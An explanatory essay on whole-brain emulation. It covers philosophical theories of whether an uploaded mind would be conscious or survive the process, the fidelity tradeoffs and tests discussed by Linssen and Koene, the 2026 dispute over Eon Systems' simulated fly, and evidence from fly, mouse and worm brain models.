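The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini says the case for uploading rests on three assumptions: that we can build realistic computer simulations of human brains, that these simulations would have conscious minds like the originals', and that a person's mind would survive the process. He considers the first two implausible and the third false. Someone who accepted the first two could still reject the third, because a conscious simulation might be a new mind that resembled the old one.

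Piccinini's doubts about the first two fit his wider theory of the brain, which Seth summarises. Piccinini holds that neural computation involves both continuous and discrete signals, so it differs from what a digital computer does. He also defends the possibility that consciousness depends on functions that are not computations at all. Pumping blood is such a function. An artificial heart of plastic and metal can do it, so the material is replaceable, but a computer model of a heart does not pump blood. If experience is like this, functionalism could be true and a digital emulation of Ruth could still feel nothing. She would need a device that physically does whatever her brain does to produce experience, just as an artificial heart physically pumps blood. However, nobody has identified a function that produces experience in the way that pumping produces circulation.

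Mandelbaum argues for a more specific theory, on which consciousness arises when neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. One argument for it comes from Ned Block. In an experiment, people briefly see three rows of four letters. They say they saw all twelve but can name only three or four. But if a cue tells them which row to report after the letters have vanished, they can name three or four from that row, whichever row it is. Block infers that people experience more than they can report. This is a problem for global workspace theory, a functionalist theory on which a state is conscious when it is available to many other processes, such as speech and reasoning. The biological theory avoids the problem because it ties experience to a physical process in neurons, not to what people can report.

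Even if Block is right about the letters, his argument counts only against theories that equate experience with availability. An emulation that copied the processing in Ruth's visual cortex would also copy whatever holds the twelve letters for a moment, so it could have the same surplus of experience. Block also argues from the fact that nobody can explain how a physical process could be an experience. Mandelbaum himself doubts that this helps the biological theory, which cannot explain it either, and Chalmers says the gap is "just as wide" for neurons as for silicon. Mandelbaum concludes only that the biological theory is still a live option.

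### Seth's biological naturalism

Seth tries to say what a computer would lack. He calls his view biological naturalism, Searle's term, and means by it that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. The argument runs as follows:

1. The brain does not simply read out what the senses send it. It predicts its sensory signals and corrects the predictions when they are wrong, and what we experience is its current best guess.
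2. The brain also predicts the state of the body, such as its heart rate and blood oxygen, in order to control it. Emotions and moods come from these predictions, which is why they feel good or bad.
3. The purpose of this control is to keep the body alive, and the same work continues inside every cell, which constantly rebuilds its own parts.
4. There is therefore no clear boundary between the processes behind experience and the processes of staying alive, and consciousness probably depends on both.

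On this view, an emulation of Ruth would feel nothing, however detailed, because a computer does not rebuild itself. An artificial mind would have to be alive in some relevant sense, though not necessarily made of carbon compounds.

The weak point is the last step, which claims that the regulation must keep something really alive before anyone can feel anything. The earlier steps may explain why so much of our experience concerns the body, but this claim does not follow from them. An emulation could include a model of Ruth's body and regulate it as her brain did. Seth separates the claim that we can understand consciousness only by considering life from the claim that consciousness requires life, and he says the first is easier to defend. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. If so, a machine could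 have them without being alive.

In a later essay, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth sees something close to a contradiction in the hopes of people who want to be uploaded. The more biological detail they think an emulation needs, he argues, the less reason they have to think that computation is what matters. But detail can matter for ordinary computational reasons. To get a video effect right, for example, a Commodore 64 emulator may have to calculate what the electronics did. Seth acknowledges that biological naturalism is a minority view, that he has no conclusive argument for it and that he might be wrong.

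### Integrated information theory

In the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, living tissue has no special status. Tononi started from features that every experience is supposed to have, such as being a unified whole, and inferred that a physical system can have them only if it affects itself as a whole.

Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, explain how the theory measures this. Imagine blocking the influence of one part of a system on another, choosing the place where this would make the least difference. The difference it makes to the system's power over its own states is called φₛ. If there is somewhere to cut that makes no difference, φₛ is zero, and the supposed system is really several separate ones. A set of parts with a higher φₛ than any overlapping set is called a complex,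 and only complexes have experiences. The amount of experience is a different quantity:

Φ = Σφ_d + Σφ_r

Here φ_d measures the causes and effects that a group of parts has within the complex beyond those its members have separately, and φ_r measures how the causes and effects of different groups overlap.

Two small machines show how the same program can run on hardware that the theory treats differently. Each has two switches, A and B, and repeatedly counts from 0 to 3.

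| Count | Loop machine (A, B) | Chain machine (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the loop machine, A takes the value that B just had, and B takes the opposite of the value that A just had. In the chain machine, B flips at every step, and A flips whenever B was 1. Swapping the labels of two states turns either machine's rule into the other's, so each emulates the other by the roadmap's definition. But in the loop machine each switch affects the other, so blocking either influence would disrupt the count. In the chain machine, A has no effect on B, so blocking influence in that direction changes nothing. φₛ is therefore zero, and the two switches do not form a complex. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) gives an example of three machines, each with three units, that do the same counting but have different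 structures of cause and effect.

The two counters are not a problem for functionalists. Chalmers's definition of functional organisation includes how each component depends on the others, and the switches depend on each other differently in the two machines, so the machines differ in functional organisation. The example does show that the roadmap's formula is looser than his definition, because the formula relabels the states of the whole system without regard to its parts.

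Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied integrated information theory to a simple computer simulating a system of four on-off units. The computer had 117 units, including a clock, a memory and a program store, and needed eight updates to simulate one step of the target system. The target was a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole had a φₛ of zero and broke up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. Its structure hardly changed when it simulated a different target. Findlay and colleagues attribute these results to the computer's architecture, in which parts influence one another through a few bottlenecks. Grouping the computer's parts into larger units did not remove the difference between it and the target.

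If the theory is right, an ordinary computer could emulate every neuron in Ruth's brain without having her experience. More detail would not change this, because experience would depend on the computer's circuits and not on its program. But *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that a silicon brain would be conscious as we are if its physical structure of cause and effect were very similar to a natural brain's.

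For Ruth, this would mean building hardware whose parts physically affect one another as the parts of her brain do. Under the theory, the relevant parts are whatever size gives the highest φₛ. If they turned out to be neurons, a machine with a separate circuit for each neuron and a physical link for each synapse might be conscious even if it ignored much of the chemistry, while a molecule-by-molecule emulation on an ordinary supercomputer would not be. Neuromorphic chips, which are designed to imitate nervous systems, might provide such hardware, and Marshall and colleagues propose to test a model of one. But a chip that saved space by using one circuit to calculate many neurons in turn would probably have the same bottlenecks as an ordinary computer.

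Functionalists can reply that the computer in this example works differently from the four-unit system. It looks up each next state in a stored table of the four-unit system's transitions, much like a smaller version of Block's lookup table, so they would not expect it to share that system's experience. An emulation of Ruth would instead calculate each neuron's next state from its inputs. But this reply does not refute the theory, which implies the same conclusion about the computer whatever program it runs.

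Integrated information theory also implies the outcome that Chalmers found absurd in the replacement arguments. Suppose that engineers have replaced Ruth's neurons with separate chips, wired as the neurons were, and she is still conscious. If they then moved the chips' work onto a shared computer a little at a time, her experience would fade or vanish while she went on insisting that nothing had changed. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, also accept that some very simple systems may have a little experience. The loop machine might therefore have some, while a supercomputer running Ruth's entire brain would, as a whole, have none.

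The evidence for the theory does not rule out functionalism. Marshall and colleagues point out that the theory explains why the cerebellum, which has most of the brain's neurons, seems unnecessary for consciousness. The theory also led to a test in which researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the response is. The test reliably distinguishes conscious people from those who are anaesthetised or in dreamless sleep. But this evidence comes from comparing brains with other brains, or with the same brain in another state. When a brain becomes less integrated, its functional organisation changes too, so functionalists can explain the same results.

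### What neuroscientists expect

The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* collects the opinions of six brain researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Ila Fiete, who directs a centre for computational neuroscience there, thinks transferring consciousness could be possible. Her student Catherine Liang says emulation may become a reality if consciousness depends mainly on functional organisation, but that the level of detail it needs is an open question. Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine how anyone could do it with present knowledge. He doubts that experience is reducible to simpler processes the way digestion, or even life, seems to be. Caitlin Lienkaemper accepts that a detailed simulation could in theory be conscious, but is sceptical, partly because researchers have no agreed way to measure consciousness. She also says that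 she is her body as much as her thoughts, so a conscious emulation might still not be her.

*What are memories made of?*, by Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, surveyed 312 neuroscientists. On average, respondents gave a 40 per cent probability that it will one day be possible to emulate a human brain, according to Gizmodo's *This survey asked neuroscientists if memories can be extracted from the dead* (2025). Most thought that memories have a physical basis, but they did not agree on what it is. The survey was about memory, so the 40 per cent is not an estimate of the chance that an emulation would be conscious. Seth could consistently believe that emulation is likely to be possible and that an emulation would be very unlikely to feel anything.

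### An emulation without experience

Suppose one of these critics is right, and an otherwise exact emulation of Ruth feels nothing. Then it does not have a human mind, because a human mind requires experience. It still describes her pupils accurately, writes affectionate letters to her daughter and campaigns for a new school library.

Mandelbaum doubts that an emulation without consciousness would do any of this. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so the emulation might have no desires. Many philosophers also think that beliefs are partly defined by how they combine with desires to produce action, so it might have no beliefs either. It would then be a giant calculator that nobody knew how to motivate. This worry is reasonable for a copy of Ruth's wiring that left out dopamine, but much less convincing for an exact emulation. Whatever made Ruth get up and write to the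 council would have a counterpart that made the emulation do the same, whether or not we called that counterpart a desire.

In that sense, the emulation could carry Ruth's values. It would support the same causes and change its mind when she would have, and it might get the library built. But it could not preserve everything she valued. If she loved her garden because of how it felt to sit there in the evening, the emulation could keep the garden weeded but could not feel that enjoyment.

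The emulation has a weaker claim to be Ruth. Chalmers says that if all that remained of him were an upload with no capacity for consciousness, arguably he would not exist. Someone who thinks identity consists in memory and character might disagree, since the emulation has the records of Ruth's past and acts as she would. But the emulation fails success criterion 6c, which requires that Ruth could rationally dread its future pain as her own, because it will never be in pain.

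## The view that fidelity is a matter of degree and depends on the purpose

On this view, an emulation resembles the original to some degree, and how much resemblance is enough depends on the emulation's purpose. Engineers building one would have to decide how accurate to make it, whether or not philosophers had agreed on what a mind needs. They would face many small choices, mostly between a slightly better model and a slightly cheaper one.

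Linssen and Koene (2025) develop this view in the most detail in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*. Both belong to the Carboncopies Foundation, and Koene is the neuroscientist who criticised the roadmap. They assume for the sake of argument that emulation is feasible, set aside the disputes about consciousness and identity, and ask how a builder should decide what to leave out of an emulation.

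### Matching a profile

Linssen and Koene define fidelity as the degree of correspondence between a person's characteristics and the emulation's. To measure it, psychologists would give Ruth a large set of tests before her scan and later give the emulation the same tests. In one, she would watch a series of letters and say when one matched the letter a few places back. In another, she would see the word "red" printed in green and name the color of the ink. Others would cover planning, language, manual skill, social understanding, her professional expertise and her memories of her own life. The more closely the two sets of scores matched, the higher the fidelity would be.

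The emulation is supposed to match Ruth's scores, even the bad ones. If she is dyslexic, her emulation should be too, and one that read fluently would be less faithful, although many people would call it an improvement. Linssen and Koene expect some people to want improvements, and Ruth might well ask the builder to remove her dyslexia. But if it disappears unintentionally, the model has a fault that may also have changed other things nobody has noticed.

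A profile is hard to reduce to one number because someone would have to decide whether a small loss of memory is worse than a small loss of patience, and Ruth might answer differently from her daughter or an employer. Linssen and Koene therefore expect different companies to offer different kinds of emulation, at different prices, rather than converge on a single best one.

### What builders would trade for fidelity

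One choice is how many compartments to divide each neuron into. A modeller can start with thousands and merge them, and the errors grow gradually as the number falls. Linssen and Koene report that there is no established rule for how many are enough. The number needed depends partly on which inputs the modeller uses to compare the simplified neuron with the detailed one.

The length of the time step matters as well. A computer advances the model in small steps, and halving their length roughly doubles the computation. If the steps are too long, neurons that should fire at slightly different moments fire at the same time.

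Lower numerical precision also reduces the storage an emulation needs. Storing one 64-bit number for each of 100 trillion synapses takes 800 terabytes, while 8-bit numbers take 100. But an 8-bit number has only 256 possible values. If an experience should strengthen a synapse by less than half the gap between adjacent values, rounding to the nearest value cancels the change, and the emulation learns nothing from the experience however often it happens.

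Builders also have to decide how much effort to spend on tracing the wiring. People who checked a reconstruction of a fruit fly larva's connectome found signs that it had missed synapses. Since synapses probably store memories, Linssen and Koene warn that such omissions could erase or distort a person's memory of their past, much as some brain injuries do. Longer processing finds more of the missing synapses, but with diminishing returns.

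These choices are hard to judge one at a time. Linssen and Koene compare them to the genetics of intelligence, where researchers have found hundreds of relevant places in the genome, each with a tiny effect. Simplifications that look harmless separately might similarly do a lot of damage together. Nobody can say in advance whether extra computing power would be better used for finer compartments or more precise numbers, so Linssen and Koene want tests of the whole emulation to guide the design.

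### How close a match chaos allows

Because brains are probably chaotic, even an excellent emulation would soon stop doing exactly what Ruth would have done. A small initial error ε grows to roughly ε × e^(λt) after time t, where λ measures how fast the system amplifies errors. If errors grew tenfold every second (an invented figure), a model initially accurate to one part in a million would stop tracking the brain's exact state after about six seconds. A scan a thousand times more accurate would add only three seconds.

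Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, which only requires errors to stay below the noise floor. Under this standard, two emulations from the same scan could behave differently from each other and from Ruth, as long as each stayed within the range expected of her under the same noise or chaos. Sandberg and Bostrom also point out that noise does not stop a brain from having meaningful states. For example, Ruth recognises her daughter every time, even though her neurons never fire in quite the same pattern twice.

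This standard has to cover how often the emulation does something, as well as whether Ruth might have done it. If Ruth ignores one in fifty of her daughter's calls and the emulation ignores all of them, each ignored call is still something Ruth might have done, so only someone who counted the calls would notice the error.

An experimenter can measure a neuron's noise floor fairly easily by repeating a stimulus and seeing how much the response varies. Nobody can put a whole person back in the same state, so psychologists would have to test Ruth twice and compare her answers. The result is only approximate, because she may remember her first answers and so look more consistent than she is, or she may have changed her mind between tests.

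### How a good average can hide a serious error

Suppose Ruth answers 1,000 questions about her opinions, habits and relationships, and two weeks later gives the same answer to 900 of them. Technicians then scan her brain. After two weeks of simulated life, the emulation answers the same questions and matches 880 of her latest answers. It therefore agrees with Ruth 97.8 per cent as often as she agreed with herself (880 ÷ 900).

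That is an excellent score, and the gap might be due to chance, since two equally faithful sets of answers would typically differ by about 14 matches if the questions are independent. But suppose that 30 of the questions are about how far Ruth trusts her family, and that all 20 extra errors are on those questions.

| Questions | Number | Ruth repeats | Emulation matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in her family | 30 | 27 (90%) | 7 (23%) |
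| Everything else | 970 | 873 (90%) | 873 (90%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 880 (88%) |

An emulation of a woman named Ruth might match her as closely as she matches herself on every subject except her daughter, whom it suspects, as Ruth does not, of being after the money. If the errors were spread evenly over all subjects, the overall score would be the same, but the family might never notice them.

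Testers could prevent this by setting a minimum score for each trait. Ruth's own score on the family questions would usually vary by only one or two, so 7 out of 30 could not be chance. But if the testers checked 100 traits, and a perfect emulation had a 5 per cent chance of failing each one, it would fail about five. They would have to test those traits again with new questions. They would still know nothing about traits that nobody had thought to test.

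A copy can also score too well, by matching a person's answers more often than she matches her own. Suppose Ruth says yes to a certain question 95 per cent of the time, at random. She will give the same answer on two occasions 90.5 per cent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), but a copy that always says yes will match her 95 per cent of the time. The copy scores higher because it never varies its answer. Testing the emulation twice would reveal this, since a faithful one should disagree with itself about as often as she does.

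### Tests that could reveal hidden differences

Zanichelli and colleagues say that the field has no standard criteria for judging emulations. They want tests of how an emulation behaves in a body and responds to controlled disturbances, as well as how well it predicts brain activity.

Linssen and Koene would compare brain activity by how often neurons fire, how their spikes are spaced and how closely different cells' activity is related. The Carboncopies Foundation wants testers to make such comparisons even when an animal is doing nothing, because a model's behaviour then gives no clue to what is happening inside it. A mismatch would be hard to interpret, however, because researchers generally cannot read the content of a thought from spikes. They could not tell whether a small timing error affected a person's love of her garden or nothing at all.

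Testing in unfamiliar situations is useful because a model may do well only on what its makers fitted it to. In September 2026, after the release of a map of a male fruit fly's nervous system, enthusiasts posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked into a fly that appeared to play a game of slicing blocks in time to music. Its maker said it had been overtrained on a single track and could not play others. A suitable test for Ruth's emulation might be a dilemma unlike anything in her past, although the testers could then compare its response only with her friends' guesses about what she would have done.

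Researchers can test the causes inside a model more directly by disturbing the brain and the model in the same way. In an animal, they can use light to switch chosen neurons on or off and see whether the same change in the model has the same effects. With a human volunteer, they would have to use gentler methods. They could record how Ruth behaves after a sleepless night or two glasses of wine, then simulate the same conditions in her emulation. Linssen and Koene also include reactions to mystical experiences, which simulated drugs could induce. A model that had only learned Ruth's ordinary behaviour would probably get these reactions wrong.

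To test whether the emulation has her private memories, Ruth could write questions about things she has never told anyone and leave the sealed answers with a lawyer. A behavioural copy could not know the answers, so correct ones would be strong evidence that the scan had captured her memories. Some questions should be about events that never happened, to catch an emulation that fills gaps with plausible inventions.

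Long-term learning is the hardest thing to test. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models by whether they can learn over seconds, days or years, but the scan destroys Ruth's brain, so testers could not compare the emulation with a living Ruth ten years later. They could check only that it was developing as some human being might. Even its early changes would be hard to interpret. Linssen and Koene expect that losing a biological body could alter anyone's personality, needs and goals, and they suggest testing immediately after the upload to separate technical errors from the person's reaction to the change.

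Researchers can avoid the missing-original problem by testing reconstruction methods on artificial neural circuits that they fully understand. The Carboncopies Foundation's *The Brain Emulation Challenge* describes a platform that generates such circuits. Contestants receive simulated brain data and try to reconstruct the circuit, and the platform scores the reconstruction's wiring, internal activity and behaviour. The foundation's *Meaningful operations in core neuronal circuits* gives practice examples, including a seven-neuron circuit that fires when exactly one of two inputs is active and another circuit that stores seven patterns representing places in a maze. The report on each attempt lists the changes that would correct the contestant's wiring.

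This is a good test of reconstruction methods, but it cannot show that the artificial neurons include everything that matters in real ones. The Foundation says that some of its assumptions about how neurons carry information are almost certainly wrong or incomplete. Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive battery of tests as necessary but not sufficient for judging fidelity.

### The dispute over partial uploads

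The question of degree became a public argument in March 2026, when Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with 91 per cent behavioural accuracy.

In *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (The Verge, 2026), he responded to experts' criticisms by saying that he did not think of uploading as binary. He said there were "different levels", and that reaching the level people might want for themselves would take much more work. There is a reasonable case for this view. Every emulation will lose something, so a standard that allowed no loss would rule out all of them, and no particular synapse marks the point where a model becomes an upload. The philosopher Tom McClelland told The Verge that Eon had at best uploaded some of the fly's mind, and therefore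 some of the fly.

The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston rejects the idea of a partial upload in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. He compares uploading a fly to uploading a photograph, where the file on the computer is the photograph and nobody would call a rough sketch of it a partial upload. If using some of an animal's wiring were enough, he argues, the brain model that Eon borrowed would already have been a partial upload in 2024, as would any other model based on real anatomy. He thinks an uploaded fly should be able to do everything the original could, respond to new situations as the original would have, and have realistic internal activity.

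The photograph is a better example for Andregg than it looks, because most photographs on the internet have lost some detail to compression. People still call a compressed copy the same photograph because the loss is too small to see. But this reasoning doesn't apply to Eon's fly, which is much closer to the sketch. The example suggests that an upload could lose some detail but would still have to meet a demanding minimum.

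The Carboncopies Foundation takes nearly that position. It accepts that the purpose of an emulation determines the criteria, and that researchers have not agreed on a full list. For an upload, though, it asks whether the model has the animal's internal sense of direction, changes state as the animal does, and carries one individual's memories or synaptic strengths. If not, the Foundation calls the model generic. Eon's fly would fail on the last point because, as The Verge noted, its parts came from several animals.

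The Verge's reporter could not work out what the 91 per cent figure measured. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, said that the company's later technical post had not explained it either, and that the simulated fly does not fly. To interpret a figure like this, a reader would need to know which behaviours Eon tested, how consistent real flies are, and what a simple script would have scored. Eon Systems said in the technical post that it was drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads. Andregg's idea of levels would be much easier to defend if each level had published tests that a model could fail.

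### Whether a score can settle rights or survival

Laws often turn a matter of degree into a yes or no, as when a driver's eyesight must meet a set standard to get a licence. Linssen and Koene similarly propose rules on the minimum acceptable fidelity of emulations, which could work as "human rights"-type laws. They worry that people who could afford only a cheap emulation might live with mental impairments, or with disorders that do not occur in nature. They also want clear liability when a faulty upload, or years of running at low fidelity, harms someone.

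Such rules would define what a company owes an emulation that already has moral status. Using the same threshold to decide which emulations have that status would be a mistake, because a company could then escape its duties by doing bad work. An emulation that fell below the minimum would have no rights against it. Resemblance to the original is also the wrong test of moral status. An emulation that was nothing like Ruth might still be able to suffer, and matching her on every behavioural test would not prove that an emulation could suffer. Linssen and Koene acknowledge that there is no agreement on which capacities give a being moral status. Possible answers include consciousness, self-awareness and the ability to act on one's own motives, and each would need its own test.

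A threshold for survival is harder to set. A legislature can choose a pass mark for eyesight because some cutoff is needed, but lowering the threshold for an emulation from 98 to 97 per cent cannot make Ruth survive. A score of 98 per cent also does not mean that she has a 98 per cent chance of surviving, or that 98 per cent of her will survive. Two emulations from the same scan could get the same score, and she could not be literally identical to both.

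*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) surveyed people who work on preserving the dying for possible revival. It asked whether whole-brain emulation could be genuine revival with continuity of experience, and offered "mostly or fully" as a single answer. The paper concedes that "mostly" and "fully" are different and should perhaps be separate options in future. It also notes that the answer clearly depends on the emulation's fidelity, and perhaps on its hardware.

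Asking the emulation whether the person survived would not help. One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving in this way would be enthusiastic too. If Ruth went into the scanner convinced that she was about to die, her emulation might wake up and insist that Ruth had died.

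## How much biological detail can be left out, judged from simulated nervous systems

Researchers can test for scale separation, a level below which details stop mattering, by leaving some biology out of a model and comparing the model with a living animal. Most of the useful evidence comes from small animals. The fruit fly is the best subject so far, because researchers have mapped the wiring of its whole brain and know from experiments what many of its neurons do.

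### A fly brain built from identical neurons

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built the model that Eon Systems later used in its virtual fly. It has about 127,400 neurons, connected according to the fly's connectome, and every one of them follows the same rule:

τ d*v*/d*t* = (*v*₀ − *v*) + *g*

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *v*₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and *g* is the combined input from other neurons' spikes, which fades within milliseconds. Excitatory input raises the voltage, which then leaks back towards rest at a speed set by τ (20 milliseconds). If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each incoming spike changes *g* by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two cells, raising it if the sender is excitatory and lowering it if the sender is inhibitory.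 The team adjusted only the 0.275 value and took the other constants from earlier work on flies. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses would have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

The model leaves out neuromodulators, the shapes of the neurons, and gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells. It also has no spontaneous activity, so no neuron fires until someone stimulates the model.

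Shiu and colleagues used the model to predict which neurons make a fly extend its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds with. When they stimulated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 run out of 100. They then simulated activating 106 cell types, one at a time, and used light to activate the same types in living flies. The model predicted that activating 11 of the types would extend the proboscis, and 10 of them did. Another 4 types also extended it in living flies, which the model had not predicted.

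Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons attracted flies to food. The model predicted instead that these neurons would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not on strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both predictions.

Of the 164 predictions that the team could test, 91 per cent were right. That figure makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because most of the 106 cell types in one experiment have no effect on the proboscis. A model that always predicted "no effect" would have been right for 92 of them (87 per cent). Excluding that experiment, Shiu and colleagues put the accuracy at 84 per cent. The predictions are also mostly about whether a neuron responds or matters, and the team did not expect the model to get exact firing rates right.

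Some of the model's errors suggest which biological details it lacks. A cell type called Phantom seems to trigger feeding by silencing another inhibitory neuron, but the model can't reproduce this because its neurons have no spontaneous activity to silence. The model also failed on a type called Usnea, perhaps because it leaves out neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that neurons release as signals. Disabling a gene that Usnea cells need to process neuropeptides impaired feeding, just as silencing the cells did.

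### The same neurons with a nerve cord and a body

In October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues applied the same rule and constants to a larger map, covering the brain and nerve cord of one female fly (*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*). Their model has 172,433 neurons. They chose 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew and wrote down the criteria for success before running each test.

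Seven pathways passed, meaning that the target neurons responded as they do in the animal and lost that response when the team shuffled the connections. Four failed, and another four gave mixed results, such as working only after the team added something the map lacked. In general, a pathway worked if it supplied at least about 2 per cent of its target's input synapses, although that figure depends on the model's constants. This suggests that wiring alone is a good guide to strong pathways but not to weak ones.

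The team also put the network in a simulated body and had it search for 32 odour sources placed behind walls in nine arenas.

| What controlled the fly | Average number of sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 |
| Shuffled wiring | 5.80 |
| Measured wiring without the mushroom body | 3.45 |
| A random walk | 2.20 |

The mushroom body is the region where a fly learns about odours. The shuffled network kept each neuron's number of connections and its effect on other cells, so the large difference must come from which neurons connect to which. Minnick and colleagues trained no part of the model or its links to the body, so the main objection to the digital sphinx doesn't apply to their result.

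The wiring contributed less to the navigation than the table suggests. A hand-written rule calculated each turn by comparing the smell on the fly's left and right. The network mainly supplied a single number for how attractive the odour was, which scaled the turn. When the team removed the mushroom body, which has more than 4,000 neurons, and fixed this number at 1.44, close to its normal value, the fly reached all three sources in a test arena every time. The experiment is good evidence that the wiring produces roughly the right value, but it does not show that the wiring can steer a fly.

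### A visual system with 734 unknown numbers

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modeled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They kept the wiring fixed and assumed that all neurons of one type have the same properties, which left only 734 unknown constants. They found these by training the model to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neural activity.

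They did this 50 times from different starting points and compared the ten best models with the findings of 26 earlier studies. Biologists had established whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light or to dark, and the typical prediction of the ten models was right for all 32. The models also identified the cells that detect motion in particular directions.

The team then removed information from the model to see which details mattered. With the right wiring but random constants, the model still correctly predicted which cells prefer light or dark, but not which directions of motion they prefer. Merging four closely related subtypes of motion detector into one did not make the predictions worse, but treating all excitatory neurons as a single type made them much worse. Someone building an emulation could therefore ignore some distinctions between cells but not others, and it would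 be hard to know which without testing.

The right wiring and the right task did not fully determine how the simulated cells behaved. One cell type responds to upward motion in real flies. Some of the 50 models reproduced this, but in others the same cells preferred downward motion or had no preference. The average task error was 5.297 for the upward group and 5.316 for the downward group, a difference of less than half a per cent, so performance alone could hardly separate them. A recording from that cell type would show which models were right about it, and would also determine the properties of two types that feed into it. If the same is true of human brains, a few well-chosen recordings from Ruth before her scan could remove a lot of uncertainty.

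Lappalainen and colleagues think the method works partly because neurons connect to so few of their possible partners. They tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, by trying to recover each network's activity from its wiring. The typical correlation was 0.85 when the network had 10 per cent of the possible connections and 0.38 when it had 80 per cent. Adding rough estimates of the connection strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 in both cases.

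This is encouraging because brains are sparsely connected too. But the fly model does only one of the visual system's many jobs. The team also built it by combining pieces of different maps and repeating an average pattern across the eye, so it represents a typical fly and can't show how much detail emulating an individual would need.

### Simple and detailed neurons in the same mouse network

The most direct way to test a simplification is to run two models that differ only in that simplification. The Allen Institute did this with a patch of the mouse's primary visual cortex. In the simplified version, every neuron is a single point that adds up its inputs and fires. In the detailed version, the neurons in the central part have branches divided into compartments. Billeh, Gratiy and colleagues (2018), in *Building and simulating a biophysically detailed network model*, report that these detailed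 neurons make up some 51,000 of the model's 230,000. Each neuron has the same position, inputs and outputs in both versions, so the test roughly compares detail levels 4 and 5.

The two versions produced similar distributions of firing rates, which is evidence that the shape of each neuron may not matter much for reproducing those distributions. Beniaguev and colleagues found that imitating a single detailed cortical cell takes a seven-layer artificial neural network, but much of that complexity might average out across a large network of neurons.

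But firing rates are a coarse measure. Two networks can have equally active neurons and still differ in when the spikes occur or in what they would learn. The similarity is also partly a result of how the models were made, since Billeh, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Systematic integration of experimental data in biologically realistic models*, fitted the simple neurons to the same laboratory recordings as the detailed ones. And the wiring comes from published studies and surveys of many animals, not from one mouse's connectome. Other researchers have nevertheless found the simpler version good enough for studying how the cortex responds when what the animal sees suddenly changes, in *Modeling circuit mechanisms of opposing cortical responses to visual flow perturbations*.

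### The worm that nobody has emulated

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, and Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten complete connectomes since then. Models of the worm can reproduce particular behaviours, and an open-source project called OpenWorm has spent years building a simulation of the whole animal. But nobody has shown that an emulation matches a real worm's behaviour and internal activity. This suggests that a wiring diagram is not enough, since the worm should have been the easiest case.

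Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, investigated what the diagram was missing. They engineered worms whose neurons fired in response to light and glowed when active. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron in the worm's head with a laser and recorded which others responded. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

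Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to affect each other. But many directly connected pairs showed no effect, and some pairs with almost no path between them affected each other strongly. The team compared the results with a standard simulation based on the connectome. The simulated responses matched so badly that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Letting the computer choose the best strength and sign for every connection helped, but the match was still poor.

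Part of the explanation is that neurons also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells the neurons do not touch. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that cannot release most of these chemicals normally. In ordinary worms, the neuron RID strongly affected several distant cells despite having few, weak outgoing connections. These effects were weaker or absent in the mutants. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only this way, some in less than a second, although biologists had mostly thought of such signals as slow adjustments to a neuron's sensitivity.

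These results call for caution because the worms were immobilised and the engineered strain crawls at no more than a fifth of normal speed. The simulation relied on assumptions about timing that may be wrong. The mutants' responses fitted the wiring only slightly better, so drifting chemicals do not explain most of the mismatch. A chemical can spread through a worm's head much faster than through a human brain, so such rapid signalling may matter less in people.

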